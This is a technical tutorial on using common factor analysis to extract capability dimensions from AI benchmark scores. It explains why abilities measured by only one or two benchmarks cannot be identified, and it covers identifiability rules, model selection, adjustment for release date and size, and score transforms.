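# Extracting and reporting capability dimensions when an AI benchmark suite has only one or two tests for each

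## What factor analysis does with a table of benchmark scores

Common factor analysis is a family of statistical methods that explain the correlations among a set of tests by a few unobserved variables, called common factors, each of which affects at least two of the tests. Psychologists developed it for tests of human ability. Researchers now also apply it to benchmark suites (sets of benchmarks whose scores they analyse together), with AI models as the test-takers.

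Factor analysis cannot find an ability that affects only one test in a suite, however good that test is. The method works from the correlations between tests, and such an ability adds nothing to them. If a suite has only one test of puzzle solving, for example, the lack of a puzzle factor in the results is not evidence that AI models are equally good at puzzles. With a second puzzle test, the ability does add to the correlation between the two tests, but that one number is usually not enough to determine how strongly each test depends on the ability.

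Factor analysis dates from 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren's grades in different subjects all correlated. He explained the pattern by a single general factor, "general intelligence". Shalizi (2016) recounts in *Factor Models* that music grades did not fit, and that Spearman concluded musical ability lay outside general intelligence. Shalizi, a statistician, considers it a fallacy to infer a single real intelligence from the pattern, because other models imply the same pattern. The pattern later did not hold in larger batteries of tests, and Louis Thurstone extended the method to several factors, which is essentially the version analysts still use.

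### From scores to correlations

Factor analysis starts with a table that has one row for each AI model and one column for each benchmark. Benchmarks use different scales, such as percentages of correct answers or ratings from head-to-head comparisons, so the analyst first standardises each column to mean 0 and variance 1. To find the correlation between two benchmarks, the analyst multiplies each model's two standardised scores and averages the products over all the models. The correlation is 1 if every model has the same standardised score on both benchmarks, and 0 if the two sets of scores have no linear relationship.

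Seven benchmarks form 21 pairs, each with its own correlation. The basic method uses only these correlations and the number of AI models, which determines how precisely the correlations are estimated. It does not use the benchmarks' names, their questions or what their designers intended them to measure.

The common factor model describes each AI model's scores as

x = Λf + u

Here x is the list of one AI model's standardised scores, and f is its standing on the common factors. The table Λ (capital lambda) holds the loadings, which are the weights of the factors in each score. The part of each score that the common factors don't account for is u. In the simplest version, the factors have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, so each loading is the correlation between a factor and a test.

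Standardising costs nothing, as Shalizi notes. The assumptions that can fail are the ones about missing correlations: the remainder u of one benchmark must correlate neither with the factors nor with the remainder of any other benchmark. Grant them, and two benchmarks can correlate only through factors they share. To see this, multiply out the scores of benchmarks i and j and average over AI models. Every term that contains a u averages to zero, and so does every product of two different factors. What is left is

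r(i, j) = λ(i, 1) λ(j, 1) + λ(i, 2) λ(j, 2) + …

with one product of loadings for each common factor. A factor with a zero loading on either benchmark contributes zero to their correlation.

### What makes up a test's variance

The same multiplication, applied to a benchmark and itself, gives its variance, which standardising has set to 1. The variance has three parts:

1 = communality + specific variance + error variance

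A test's communality is the share of its variance that the common factors explain. If the factors are uncorrelated, it equals the sum of the test's squared loadings. Specific variance is repeatable but not shared with any other test in the suite. For example, a puzzle benchmark has specific variance if some AI models are consistently better at puzzles than their other scores would predict, and no other benchmark in the suite involves puzzles. If a second puzzle benchmark were added, that variance would become common, so whether variance is specific depends on the other tests in the suite.

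Error variance is the part of the variance in scores that would change if someone gave the benchmark again with new questions or new runs. The *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, lists a science benchmark with 40 questions and five attempts at each. Averaging five attempts removes much of the luck in single runs, but not the luck in which 40 questions the test contains. A test's reliability is the share of its variance that is not error, which is communality plus specific variance.

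Standard factor analysis divides each test's variance into only two parts, the communality and the uniqueness, which is specific variance plus error variance. It cannot separate specific variance from error variance using the correlations between tests, because neither affects those correlations. *Factor Analysis Procedures Revisited from the Comprehensive Model* (Adachi, 2022) examines two less common procedures that do separate them.

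A test's uniqueness, u, is the sum of its specific variance and its error, and the specific part can be large. Revelle (2024), in *The seductive beauty of latent variable models*, looked at nine questionnaire items on impulsivity. Different items correlated only .11 on average, which would normally look like a sign of noisy items. But when the same people answered again several weeks later, each item correlated .52 with its earlier score. If the items load about equally on one factor, then roughly .11 of an item's variance was common, .41 was specific and .48 was error. People may remember their earlier answers, which would inflate the .52, and a single questionnaire item is a much cruder measure than a benchmark with hundreds of questions, so these figures do not carry over to AI. It is still a mistake to read a benchmark's uniqueness as its error, and textbook language encourages that reading.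 Shalizi, for example, treats u as noise throughout. When a suite has only one test for an ability, the variance specific to that ability is counted in u.

### A suite of seven benchmarks

An invented suite of seven benchmarks illustrates the parts. All seven load .8 on a general factor, which is a common factor on which all or nearly all tests in a suite load. Four of them, called plain benchmarks below, measure nothing else. Two are vision benchmarks, which also load .5 on a vision factor. The last is a puzzle benchmark, which also loads .5 on a puzzle ability that no other test in the suite measures. The general factor, the vision factor and puzzle ability are uncorrelated.

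| Benchmark | General loading | Further loading | Communality | Specific variance | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (four, each) | .8 | none | .64 | 0 | .36 |
| Vision (two, each) | .8 | .5 on vision | .89 | 0 | .11 |
| Puzzle (one) | .8 | .5 on puzzle ability | .64 | .25 | .11 |

Vision is a doublet in this suite, meaning that it is an ability beyond the general factor and exactly two tests measure it. Puzzle ability is a singlet, which only one test measures. The two abilities affect scores equally on the benchmarks that involve them, and all three benchmarks have a reliability of .89, so the abilities differ only in how many tests measure them.

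Any two benchmarks share the general factor, so their loadings on it contribute .8 × .8 = .64 to their correlation. The two vision benchmarks also share the vision factor, which adds .5 × .5 = .25 and brings their correlation to .89. The other 20 of the 21 correlations are all .64. The puzzle benchmark therefore looks the same as a plain benchmark, because each correlates .64 with every other test and has a uniqueness of .36, even though .25 of the puzzle benchmark's uniqueness is a real ability and a plain benchmark's is all error.

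These are the true values, which an analyst would get only from an unlimited number of AI models. In a table with a few dozen rows, the 21 correlations would scatter around these values.

### Components, rotation and factor scores

Many analyses of AI benchmarks use principal component analysis, which resembles factor analysis but computes the weighted sums of test scores that have the largest possible variance. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies it to a large collection of benchmark results. The first component accounts for about half the variance and has positive weights on the benchmarks. Principal component analysis has no counterpart to u. In the example, the seven standardised benchmarks have a total variance of 7. Factor analysis attributes 4.98 of this to common factors and sets the other 2.02 aside, while principal component analysis distributes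 all 7 among its components. A component can therefore contain specific variance and error from single tests. For that reason, Zhu (2026) chose common factors over components in *One Capability or Many?*, which studies whether benchmarks built to resemble paid work measure something distinct.

Factor analysis has an ambiguity that components lack. With two or more common factors, an analyst can rotate the axes and adjust the loadings to match without changing the correlations the model reproduces. In the example, one set of axes gives the general factor and the vision factor described above. Another gives a first factor on which the vision benchmarks load .94 and the other five load .68, and a second factor on which those five load .42 and the vision benchmarks load zero. Both versions reproduce the correlations of .64 and .89, so they fit the data equally well, but the first looks like "general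 ability plus vision" and the second more like "vision-heavy ability plus everything except vision". Analysts usually pick the rotation that leaves the simplest pattern of large and small loadings. Some rotations, including Zhu's, also let the factors correlate, and a loading is then a weight rather than a correlation.

A factor score is an estimate of where one AI model stands on a factor, because nobody observes f. The regression method takes a weighted sum of the benchmark scores, with weights chosen to minimize the expected squared error. For the general factor in the example, the weights are about .19 for each plain benchmark and .11 for each vision benchmark. The vision benchmarks get less weight because they partly repeat each other. The puzzle benchmark also gets .19, since its correlations are those of a plain benchmark. Puzzle ability has no factor or score of its own, but each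 standard deviation of it adds about .09 to the general score, so an AI model with exceptional puzzle ability receives a slightly higher general score than it should.

### Why the question comes up for AI

Scores on AI benchmarks correlate strongly even when the benchmarks seem to have little in common. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks in four categories (mathematics, coding, reasoning and other) and found a median correlation of .73 overall, .79 between benchmarks in the same category and .68 between benchmarks in different categories. These are rank correlations, which compare the order of the AI models on two benchmarks and ignore the size of the gaps between their scores. Epoch AI preferred them because scores level off as models approach the maximum, which makes the relationship between two benchmarks nonlinear.

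The .68 is close to the invented suite's .64, but the gap between .68 and .79 is much smaller than the gap between .64 and .89. If we treat the gap, very roughly, as the product of two equal loadings on a category factor, a gap of .11 implies loadings of about .33, compared with .5 in the invented suite. This leaves some room for separate abilities in mathematics or coding, but they are weak compared with whatever the benchmarks all share.

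Some of that agreement comes from the choice of AI models. One measure in the comparison covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Some pairs of benchmarks in Epoch AI's data also had only five models in common, too few for a precise correlation. Correlations between benchmarks, and the factors an analyst extracts from them, depend on which AI models are included.

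Studies with fuller tables found similar patterns. In July 2026, Zhu analysed public leaderboard scores for 96 model configurations (each an AI model at one setting of reasoning effort) on 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of .79. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 AI models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks correlated about as strongly with each other as they did within their own groups. Only summarisation was distinct from the other capability concepts.

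A strong general factor may not reflect a single underlying ability. Epoch AI gives two explanations that predict much the same scores. One ability may drive performance on all tasks, or developers may work separately on many unrelated abilities and improve them all at once. A smaller factor may not reflect an ability at all. When Desai and colleagues examined benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), a shared scoring format predicted a high correlation between benchmarks better than a shared concept did. Benchmarks that used a language model as the judge formed their own group. Factor analysis would report such a group as a common factor, and the analyst would still have to find out what the factor represents.

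High correlations make a single number attractive. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale of general capability. Whether anything else deserves a score depends on the smaller dimensions, where suites tend to be sparse, with few benchmarks for each ability. (A suite can also be sparse because many scores are missing, which is a separate problem.) Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index has nine evaluations in four categories: three for knowledge work and two each for coding, science and general tasks. Artificial Analysis reports visual reasoning and multilingual ability outside the index, with one test for each in its table of additional evaluations.

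Zhu faced the same situation. Only one benchmark in Zhu's pool, MMMU-Pro, combined images with text, and few of the AI models had a score on it. Requiring it would have cut the 96 complete rows to 66 at most, so Zhu left it out of the main analysis. If Zhu had kept it, its uniqueness would have included both its error and anything it measured about images that the other benchmarks did not.

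## Counting the tests behind each dimension

The number of benchmarks that measure an ability limits what the correlations can determine about it, and testing more AI models does not make up for missing benchmarks. An analyst with scores from an unlimited number of models would have no sampling error and would know the true correlations. A loading is identified if only one value fits those correlations.

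For an ability beyond the general factor, the analyst first subtracts the general factor's contribution from each correlation. The correlations that remain have to determine the loadings on the ability:

| Tests of the ability | Correlations between them | Loadings to find | What the correlations fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Nothing |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | The product of the loadings |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | Each loading |
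| 4 | 6 | 4 | Each loading, with two equations left over as checks |

### One test

In the invented suite, the analyst can work out only the puzzle benchmark's total uniqueness, which is .36. Any puzzle loading from 0 (with .36 of error) to .6 (with no error, since .6² = .36) fits the correlations. The same range fits each of the four plain benchmarks, so the analyst cannot tell which of the five benchmarks measures something extra.

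Anderson and Rubin worked out much of the mathematics of identification in *Statistical Inference in Factor Analysis* (1956). Because of this limit, they call all of a test's uniqueness "error".

The suite needs another test that involves puzzles, because improving the existing puzzle benchmark would not help. If its developers added enough questions to eliminate the error, puzzle ability would account for 28% of the variance in scores instead of 25%. After standardising, the benchmark's loading on the general factor would rise from .80 to .85, its correlation with every other benchmark would rise from .64 to .68, and its uniqueness would fall to .28. But a benchmark that measured only the general factor, with a loading of .85 and an error variance of .28, would have exactly the same correlations.

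Factor analysis software sometimes reports a factor with only one sizeable loading, which looks like the discovery of a singlet. Frühwirth-Schnatter and Lopes (2018), in *Sparse Bayesian Factor Analysis when the Number of Factors is Unknown*, call this a spurious factor and show that it can arise when an analyst asks for one more factor than the correlations require. The program can then add a factor that loads on a single test and reduce that test's uniqueness by the square of the loading, without changing any correlation.

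In the example, an analyst who extracts three factors might get a third that loads .5 on the puzzle benchmark, but this would be correct only by luck. A loading of .3 there would fit equally well, and so would a loading of .5 on a plain benchmark that measures nothing extra. Rotation can also mix the spurious factor with the real ones, so it no longer stands out as a column with one loading.

Hosszejni and Frühwirth-Schnatter (2022) point out in *Cover It Up! Bipartite Graphs Uncover Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis* that analysts easily find too many factors because extra ones do not worsen the fit. In *Sparse Bayesian factor analysis when the number of factors is unknown*, Frühwirth-Schnatter, Hosszejni and Lopes (2023) address this by classifying factors by their number of nonzero loadings. They call a factor active if it has at least two, spurious if it has one and inactive if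 it has none, and they move the spurious factors back into the uniqueness. This removes real singlets along with noise, but the correlations cannot distinguish the two.

### Two tests

The two vision benchmarks correlate .89, and the general factor accounts for .64 of that. If a and b are their loadings on the vision factor, then

a × b = .89 − .64 = .25

This is one equation with two unknowns. The only other restriction is that a communality cannot exceed 1. The general factor accounts for .64 of each vision benchmark's variance, so a² and b² can be at most .36, and each loading can be at most .6. If a is .6, b must be .25 / .6 = .417. Every pair with ab = .25, from (.417, .6) to (.6, .417), fits the correlations perfectly, including the true pair (.5, .5). The vision factor's share of one benchmark's variance could be anything from 17% to 36%.

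The range is narrower when the two tests share more. If .35 remained after the subtraction instead of .25, the share would be between 34% and 36%, which is precise enough for most purposes. If only .05 remained, the share could be anywhere from 1% to 36%. An outside estimate of the benchmarks' reliability would also narrow the range.

At each end of the range, one benchmark has a uniqueness of exactly zero. Factor analysts call a solution with a zero or negative uniqueness a Heywood case. A zero would mean that the benchmark has no error and measures nothing of its own, which isn't credible for a test with a limited number of questions. A negative uniqueness is impossible because uniqueness is a variance. Frühwirth-Schnatter and Lopes cite a 1967 study in which the statistician Karl Jöreskog frequently found Heywood cases across 11 data sets.

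A doublet, which is a factor with only two tests, can cause a Heywood case. Kano (1997), in *Exploratory Factor Analysis with a Common Factor with Two Indicators*, warns that such a factor can lead to improper solutions and that the calculation may not converge. Sampling error can produce a Heywood case even when a factor has plenty of tests, so a Heywood case is a reason to count the tests but doesn't prove that there is a doublet.

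Even with a doublet, the correlations can identify all the other loadings under conditions that Kano derives. The example meets these conditions. If the analyst correctly assumes two factors, the five benchmarks without vision must each have a uniqueness of .36, and all seven must load .8 on the general factor. Only the split between a and b remains undetermined.

Kano proposes two models for such data. The first drops the doublet as a factor and lets the remainders of the two tests correlate. In the example, each vision benchmark would have a uniqueness of .36, and the two remainders would correlate .69 (.25 / .36). This model reports only what the data contain. The second keeps the factor and assumes equal loadings, which gives .5 for each vision benchmark. Those are the true loadings in the example, but the model would also give .5 if the true loadings were .6 and .417. The assumption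 also depends on units, because loadings that are equal for percentage scores are generally unequal for standardised ones.

Users of standard software run into the same problem. In *Bifactor model*, a thread on the support forum for the statistics program Mplus, Anne (2017) asked what was wrong with a model that had 13 tests, a general factor and four smaller factors, two of which had only two tests each. Bengt Muthén, one of the program's developers, replied that each of those pairs supplied only one residual correlation to fit, and advised fixing both loadings at 1. This applies Kano's assumption of equal loadings and leaves only the factor's variance to estimate.

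### Three tests

Suppose the suite gains a third vision benchmark, which loads .8 on the general factor and c = .4 on vision. After subtracting .64 from each correlation among the three vision benchmarks, the analyst has

ab = .25, ac = .20, bc = .20

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only a:

a² = (ab × ac) / bc = (.25 × .20) / .20 = .25

So a is .5, and dividing the other products by a gives b = .5 and c = .4. (All three signs could be flipped, but that only reverses the factor's direction.) Anderson and Rubin prove that three nonzero loadings are necessary and sufficient to identify a one-factor model.

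The formula works only if all three tests share the ability. If b and c were both close to zero, the analyst would be dividing by a number close to zero, and a small error in one correlation could change the result greatly.

Three tests also provide no check on the model. They give three equations for three unknowns, so almost any three positive correlations will produce a set of loadings, whether or not a single ability lies behind them. The exceptions are correlations that imply a communality above 1. A fourth vision benchmark gives six correlations for four loadings. One factor can then fit only if the products r(1, 2) × r(3, 4), r(1, 3) × r(2, 4) and r(1, 4) × r(2, 3) are all equal, where r is now the correlation that remains after the subtraction. An analyst needs at least four tests to get evidence that they measure one ability, and not just an estimate of its strength.

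### Several factors at once

Counting equations for the whole suite doesn't show whether each dimension's loadings are identified. Seven benchmarks have 7 variances and 21 correlations, or 28 known numbers. A two-factor model has 20 unknowns once the analyst fixes the rotation. That leaves eight extra equations, but they don't help separate a from b, so the vision loadings still aren't identified.

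Having as many equations as unknowns doesn't guarantee a single solution. *Matching Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis* (Sturma, Kranzlmüller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of six tests and three factors. This case has 21 equations and 21 unknowns, but two different sets of uniquenesses (the variance in each test that the factors don't explain) usually fit.

Anderson and Rubin give a condition that guarantees identification of the uniquenesses and communalities. Whichever test the analyst deletes from the table of loadings for m factors, the remaining tests must contain two non-overlapping sets of m tests. The loadings within each set must distinguish all m factors, which means that each set's loading matrix must have rank m. This condition extends the formula for three tests. With one factor, each set is a single test, and the analyst can calculate the deleted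 test's communality from its correlations with the other two and their correlation with each other.

In the original suite, m is 2. If one vision benchmark is removed, only one of the six remaining tests involves vision. A pair of tests can separate the general factor from the vision factor only if it includes a vision benchmark, so the analyst can form only one such pair. The condition requires two, so it fails. Anderson and Rubin prove that the condition is both necessary and sufficient for models with two factors, so no other calculation from the same correlations could succeed. Adding the third vision benchmark would satisfy the condition.

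Checking every possible deletion is tedious. The 3-5-7-9 counting rule is simpler because it uses only the pattern of zero and nonzero loadings. It requires that, for any q factors, at least 2q + 1 tests have a nonzero loading on one or more of them. Each factor therefore needs at least three tests, each pair of factors at least five, and each set of three at least seven. Hosszejni and Frühwirth-Schnatter prove that the rule is equivalent to the Anderson and Rubin condition for almost all values of the nonzero loadings, and they provide a fast way to check it. The exceptions are coincidences, such as two factors whose loadings are exactly proportional.

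In the original suite, seven tests load on the general factor, and seven load on at least one of the two factors, so both counts pass. Only two tests load on the vision factor, so that count fails.

Counting the tests for several factors together reveals problems that are harder to spot. For example, a coding factor might affect tests 1, 2 and 3, while a tool-use factor affects tests 2, 3 and 4. Each factor has the three tests it needs, but the two together affect only four tests and need five.

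A general factor also increases the number of tests needed. Suppose a suite has six tests, three for each of two abilities, and a general factor affects all six. Each ability has enough tests on its own, but the three factors together need seven. *FAQ Unidentified bi factor model*, a help page for Mplus, works through this case. The model has 24 free quantities, and the data supply 27 numbers (6 means, 6 variances and 15 covariances). But the model makes four of the covariances depend on the others, which leaves 23 independent numbers, one fewer than the 24 needed.

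*Identifiability of Bifactor Models* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) settles the question for suites of this kind, in which the tests fall into groups and each test depends on a general factor and at most one group factor. If the factors are all uncorrelated, each group factor needs at least three tests. The general factor must also affect tests in at least three groups, or in two if one of them can be split into two sets of tests, each sufficient to distinguish the general factor from the group factor. Such a split is normally possible with four tests.

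The counting rule is stricter than necessary when a suite has many zero loadings. Sturma and colleagues discuss an example with six tests and three factors. The first factor affects tests 1, 2 and 4, the second affects tests 2, 3 and 5, and the third affects tests 3, 4 and 6. The three factors together affect only six tests, so the example doesn't satisfy the rule. But tests 1, 2 and 4 share only the first factor, so the formula for three tests gives their loadings on it. The same works for the other two factors.

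Their matching criterion makes use of this by solving one factor at a time:

1. Choose a factor, and a test that loads on it and otherwise only on factors already solved.
2. Find two separate groups of other tests, equal in size, whose members can pair off so that each pair shares a different unsolved factor.
3. Check that no such pairing exists once the chosen test joins both groups. If so, the correlations determine its loading, and the factor's other loadings follow.
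4. Mark the factor as solved and go on to the next.

For the suite with three vision benchmarks, this repeats the calculation above. Three plain benchmarks determine the general factor, and the three vision benchmarks then determine the vision factor.

Sturma and colleagues compared the criteria on every loading pattern that met a basic ordering requirement and had up to seven tests and three factors. Of these 562 patterns, 174 were identifiable, of which 150 satisfied the Anderson and Rubin condition and 172 satisfied the matching criterion. With up to nine tests and four factors, 16,104 patterns satisfied the Anderson and Rubin condition and 20,951 satisfied the matching criterion.

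The gain depends on knowing in advance which loadings are zero, and for benchmarks this is usually a guess. It also doesn't help with doublets, because every factor in these models still needs at least three tests.

### When two tests are enough

These counts assume uncorrelated factors. If the factors can correlate, two tests are sometimes enough. Suppose the analyst decides that the vision benchmarks load only on a vision factor, that the other five load only on the general factor, and that the two factors correlate. In this model, general ability affects the vision benchmarks only through the vision factor.

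Let λ be a vision benchmark's loading on the vision factor, and φ the correlation between the vision and general factors. A vision benchmark correlates .64 with a plain one, so λ × φ × .8 = .64 and λφ = .8. This holds for both vision benchmarks, so they have the same λ. They correlate .89 with each other, so λ² = .89. This gives λ = .943 and φ = .8 / .943 = .848, so every parameter is identified.

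The equal loadings come from the assumption that general ability affects the two benchmarks only through vision. Under that assumption, both must combine general ability and anything peculiar to vision in the same proportion. Since they load equally on the general factor, they must also load equally on the vision-specific part, so the range of possible loadings, from (.417, .6) to (.6, .417), shrinks to (.5, .5). If the true loadings were .6 and .417, the correlations would be exactly the same, so the analyst would still find .943 for both and get a perfect fit, even though the answer was wrong.

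Equal proportions may be a fair assumption for two versions of one chart-reading test, but they are much less likely if one benchmark tests difficult mathematics about diagrams and the other tests naming objects in photographs. The correlations among these seven benchmarks cannot show whether the proportions are equal.

Even this result depends on fixing particular loadings at zero. Choosing a rotation that lets the factors correlate is not enough, because rotation does not change any test's communality.

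Fang and colleagues describe a less artificial exception, in which the smaller factors correlate with each other beyond what the general factor explains. In one of their examples, nine tests fall into groups of two, four and three, and the model is identified despite the group of two. To see why, suppose that a vision factor correlates with a coding factor. After subtracting the general factor, the analyst can compare how strongly each of the two vision benchmarks correlates with a coding benchmark. The ratio of those correlations is a / b. If the ratio is 1.44 and the product ab is .25, then a is .6 and b is .417.

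This requires a real correlation between the group factors, which the analyst must be able to separate from the general factor. Fang and colleagues show that a group factor uncorrelated with the other group factors still needs three tests.

### Counting a real suite

An analyst can do the counting before running any factor analysis:

1. List the abilities that the suite might measure, and mark which benchmarks each one should affect. Use what the benchmarks contain and not their correlations. Include a general factor and anything else that could make scores agree, such as the use of a language model as the judge, which Desai and colleagues found to link benchmarks.
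2. Count benchmarks that share questions as one. They also share the luck of which questions they contain, so their remainders correlate, and the analysis would report this as an ability.
3. Count the benchmarks for each ability. With one, factor analysis can say nothing about the ability. With two, it can show that they share something beyond the general factor, but the individual loadings are only as good as the assumption that fixes them. With three, the loadings are identified if the remaining counts also pass.
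4. Apply the counting rule to pairs and larger sets of factors, including the general factor. If the abilities don't overlap and each has at least three benchmarks, one check is enough: a suite with k abilities and a general factor needs at least 2k + 3 benchmarks.
5. If every factor has three benchmarks and every pair has five, but a larger count fails, try the matching criterion. Sturma and colleagues have published code for it.
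6. Check that every pair of benchmarks for an ability has AI models in common. If one of three pairs has none, the formula for three tests lacks a correlation.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index has nine evaluations in four categories, too few to give each category its own factor in addition to a general one. Coding, science and general tasks would be doublets, with only two tests each, and five factors need at least 11 tests in total. Adding one evaluation to each doublet would bring the total to 12, which meets that minimum. Visual reasoning and multilingual ability, which have one test each outside the index, would each need two more.

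## Preparing scores from few models with many gaps

Before extracting factors, an analyst decides which AI models to include, how to scale their scores, how to handle missing scores, and whether to keep models or tests with nearly identical scores. Each choice can strengthen, hide or create a minor factor, one that affects few tests or accounts for little of the suite's total variance.

### Which models to include

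Factors describe differences among the models in the table. If every model is equally good at vision, there will be no vision factor, no matter how many vision benchmarks the suite has.

The spread of general ability matters too. Suppose the analyst of the invented suite adds older, weaker models, so that the standard deviation of general ability doubles while vision ability and error vary as before. The general factor now contributes four times as much variance to each benchmark, and standardising the scores again shrinks everything else in proportion. Restricting the table to similar models does the opposite:

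| Spread of general ability | Vision factor's share of each vision benchmark | Correlation between the vision benchmarks | All other correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 48% | .79 | .31 |
| Original | 25% | .89 | .64 |
| Double | 9% | .96 | .88 |

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a pattern like this in real scores. The table covers 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 and 14 benchmarks, with 42% coverage. Nineteen models had scores on all five core benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The first principal component of those scores accounted for 90% of the variance. Without the science benchmark, 22 models had complete scores and the share was 93%. Krakauer then split these 22 by release date:

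| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onward | 4 | 64% |

Every period has a lower share than the pooled table, as expected if mixing old and new models inflates the general factor. Krakauer also reads the fall from 92% to 64% as a sign that models have become more specialised, but four models are too few to show this. Krakauer tested what chance can produce by shuffling each benchmark's scores among the models, which destroys any real relationship between benchmarks. With seven models and four benchmarks, the first component still reached 64% or more in one shuffle out of twenty. Chance would produce larger shares with only four models, so the 64% is not evidence of a general factor, let alone a second one. Krakauer calls the result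 for the four-model period descriptive because the shuffling test cannot be applied to four models and four benchmarks.

Comparing different studies doesn't isolate the effect of model choice either. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor that accounted for 75% of the total variance. In Zhu's 96 configurations, most of them recent, the first principal component accounted for 79%. But the two studies also used different benchmarks and methods.

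A doublet can be hard to detect when the table has few models. In the invented suite, the evidence for the vision factor is one correlation of .89 among others of .64. With 19 models, the usual 95% intervals around these values overlap, running from .73 to .96 and from .26 to .85. With 96 models, they are .84 to .93 and .50 to .74, and no longer overlap. *Exploratory Factor Analysis With Small Sample Sizes* (2009) gives 50 cases as a reasonable absolute minimum in general, and uses simulations to look for conditions in which fewer are enough. Strong loadings and many tests per factor reduce the number needed, but a doublet has only two tests.

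Narrowing the table to current models makes a minor factor larger but the estimates less precise. An analyst with enough models can analyze both the full table and the narrowed one. With few models, the results from the full table mostly reflect progress over time, while those from the narrowed table mostly reflect chance.

### Adjusting for release date and model size

An analyst can keep old models instead of dropping them by adjusting the scores for release date. The analyst fits a line to each benchmark's scores against release date and then factors the residuals, which show how far each model is above or below the level expected for its date. When Krakauer did this for the 19 models, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation fell from .82 to .71.

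When Zhu used the same adjustment, the first of three factors fell from 74.5% to 59.6% of common variance, but the 95% interval for the drop runs from −5 to 33 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no change. Zhu points out that the adjustment also removes real progress, since newer models are better partly because their developers improved them. It can also remove part of a minor factor. If vision ability improved steadily over the period, the adjustment removes that trend from both vision benchmarks and leaves only the differences among models of the same age.

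A general factor might also be little more than a measure of model size, since larger language models do better on most tests. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested this on 4,395 open models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. The tests were 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language tasks such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects.

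Kearns first fitted a curve to each subtask's scores against the logarithm of the model's parameter count. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance, depending on the subtask. Removing the variance explained by size lowered the average rank correlation between subtasks from .64 to .48. Much of what the subtasks share is therefore not a simple effect of size.

Kearns then fitted four models with five factors each. Two used raw scores and two used logit scores, which stretch out differences near the top and bottom of the scale. One model of each pair also let size predict the factors. RMSEA is a measure of misfit, where zero is perfect and values up to about .10 are acceptable by convention:

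| Scores | Size predicts the factors | RMSEA | Largest factors' shares of common variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | .088 | 72%, 16% |
| Raw | Yes | .089 | not reported |
| Logit | No | .062 | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Logit | Yes | .068 | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The logit transform broke up the dominant factor with 72%, and adding size changed almost nothing. Kearns concludes that this factor was an illusory stand-in for size because it is gone in the model that includes both changes, but it is also gone in the model in the third row, which does not include size. In the last model, size still explains between 38% and 55% of the variance in each of the three largest factors. These factors can also correlate, so a general influence can show up in their correlations instead of in a factor of its own.

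Including size improved the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, from 222,038 to 218,743 on the logit scores. Size therefore helps predict the scores, but this does not show that the general factor is only size.

For each of the 19 subtasks, Kearns also extracted factors from the other 18, fitted a regression to the lowest 80% of the subtask's scores, and used it to predict the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the factors with model size, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for model size alone. The factors had lower error than the components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference in average error is well within chance (p = .64), and about 70% of it comes from a single subtask.

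Most developers of leading commercial models don't publish parameter counts, so scores from current suites can usually be adjusted only for release date. Either adjustment is best run as a second analysis alongside the unadjusted one, because the two measure different things.

### Saturated benchmarks and the logit transform

A benchmark is saturated when most models score close to the maximum. Krakauer puts the threshold at 90%. The remaining differences between models are small and mostly due to chance, so a saturated benchmark correlates weakly with everything. If one of two vision benchmarks saturates, the suite effectively loses its vision doublet, although the table still has two vision columns. The same problem occurs when almost every model scores near zero or near the guessing rate.

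Saturation can also create a factor. Suppose one ability determines all scores, but some benchmarks are easy and others hard. The easy ones separate weak models from average ones, and the hard ones separate average models from strong ones. Easy benchmarks then correlate more with each other than with hard ones, and the analysis may produce an "easy" and a "hard" factor even though there is only one ability. Some of Kearns's factors could have arisen this way. The first already rises in small models and loads on tasks such as counting objects, while the third appears mostly in the largest models and loads on tasks with many steps. Kearns interprets them as different capabilities, but differences in difficulty would produce a similar pattern.

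The logit transform is meant to reduce this problem. It replaces a percentage score s with

log(s / (100 − s))

The logit transform, ln(score / (1 − score)), turns a rise from 50% to 55% into a step of 0.20 and a rise from 90% to 95% into a step of 0.75. This is sensible if halving the number of errors is about equally hard at every level. For multiple-choice tests, Kearns first subtracts the expected guessing score from the numerator. Scores of 0% or 100% would become infinite, so analysts first move them slightly toward the middle. Ratings from head-to-head comparisons have no maximum and need no transform.

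The transform magnifies chance differences between scores as well as differences in ability. On a benchmark with 100 questions, one more correct answer raises the transformed score by 0.04 at a score of 50% but by 0.70 at 98%. The transform cannot restore information lost to saturation, and a few models near the ceiling can dominate the benchmark's correlations.

Transforming the scores changes the factors in ways that are hard to predict. In Kearns's data, the logit transform cut the largest factor's share from 72% to 41%. In Zhu's, it raised the share from 74.5% to 91.8%, and using ranks raised it to 94.5%. The two papers' shares are not strictly comparable, because Zhu computes them before rotation and Kearns lets the factors correlate. Still, the choice of scores could determine whether an analyst who reports only one version presents a dominant general factor or several moderate ones.

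### Missing scores

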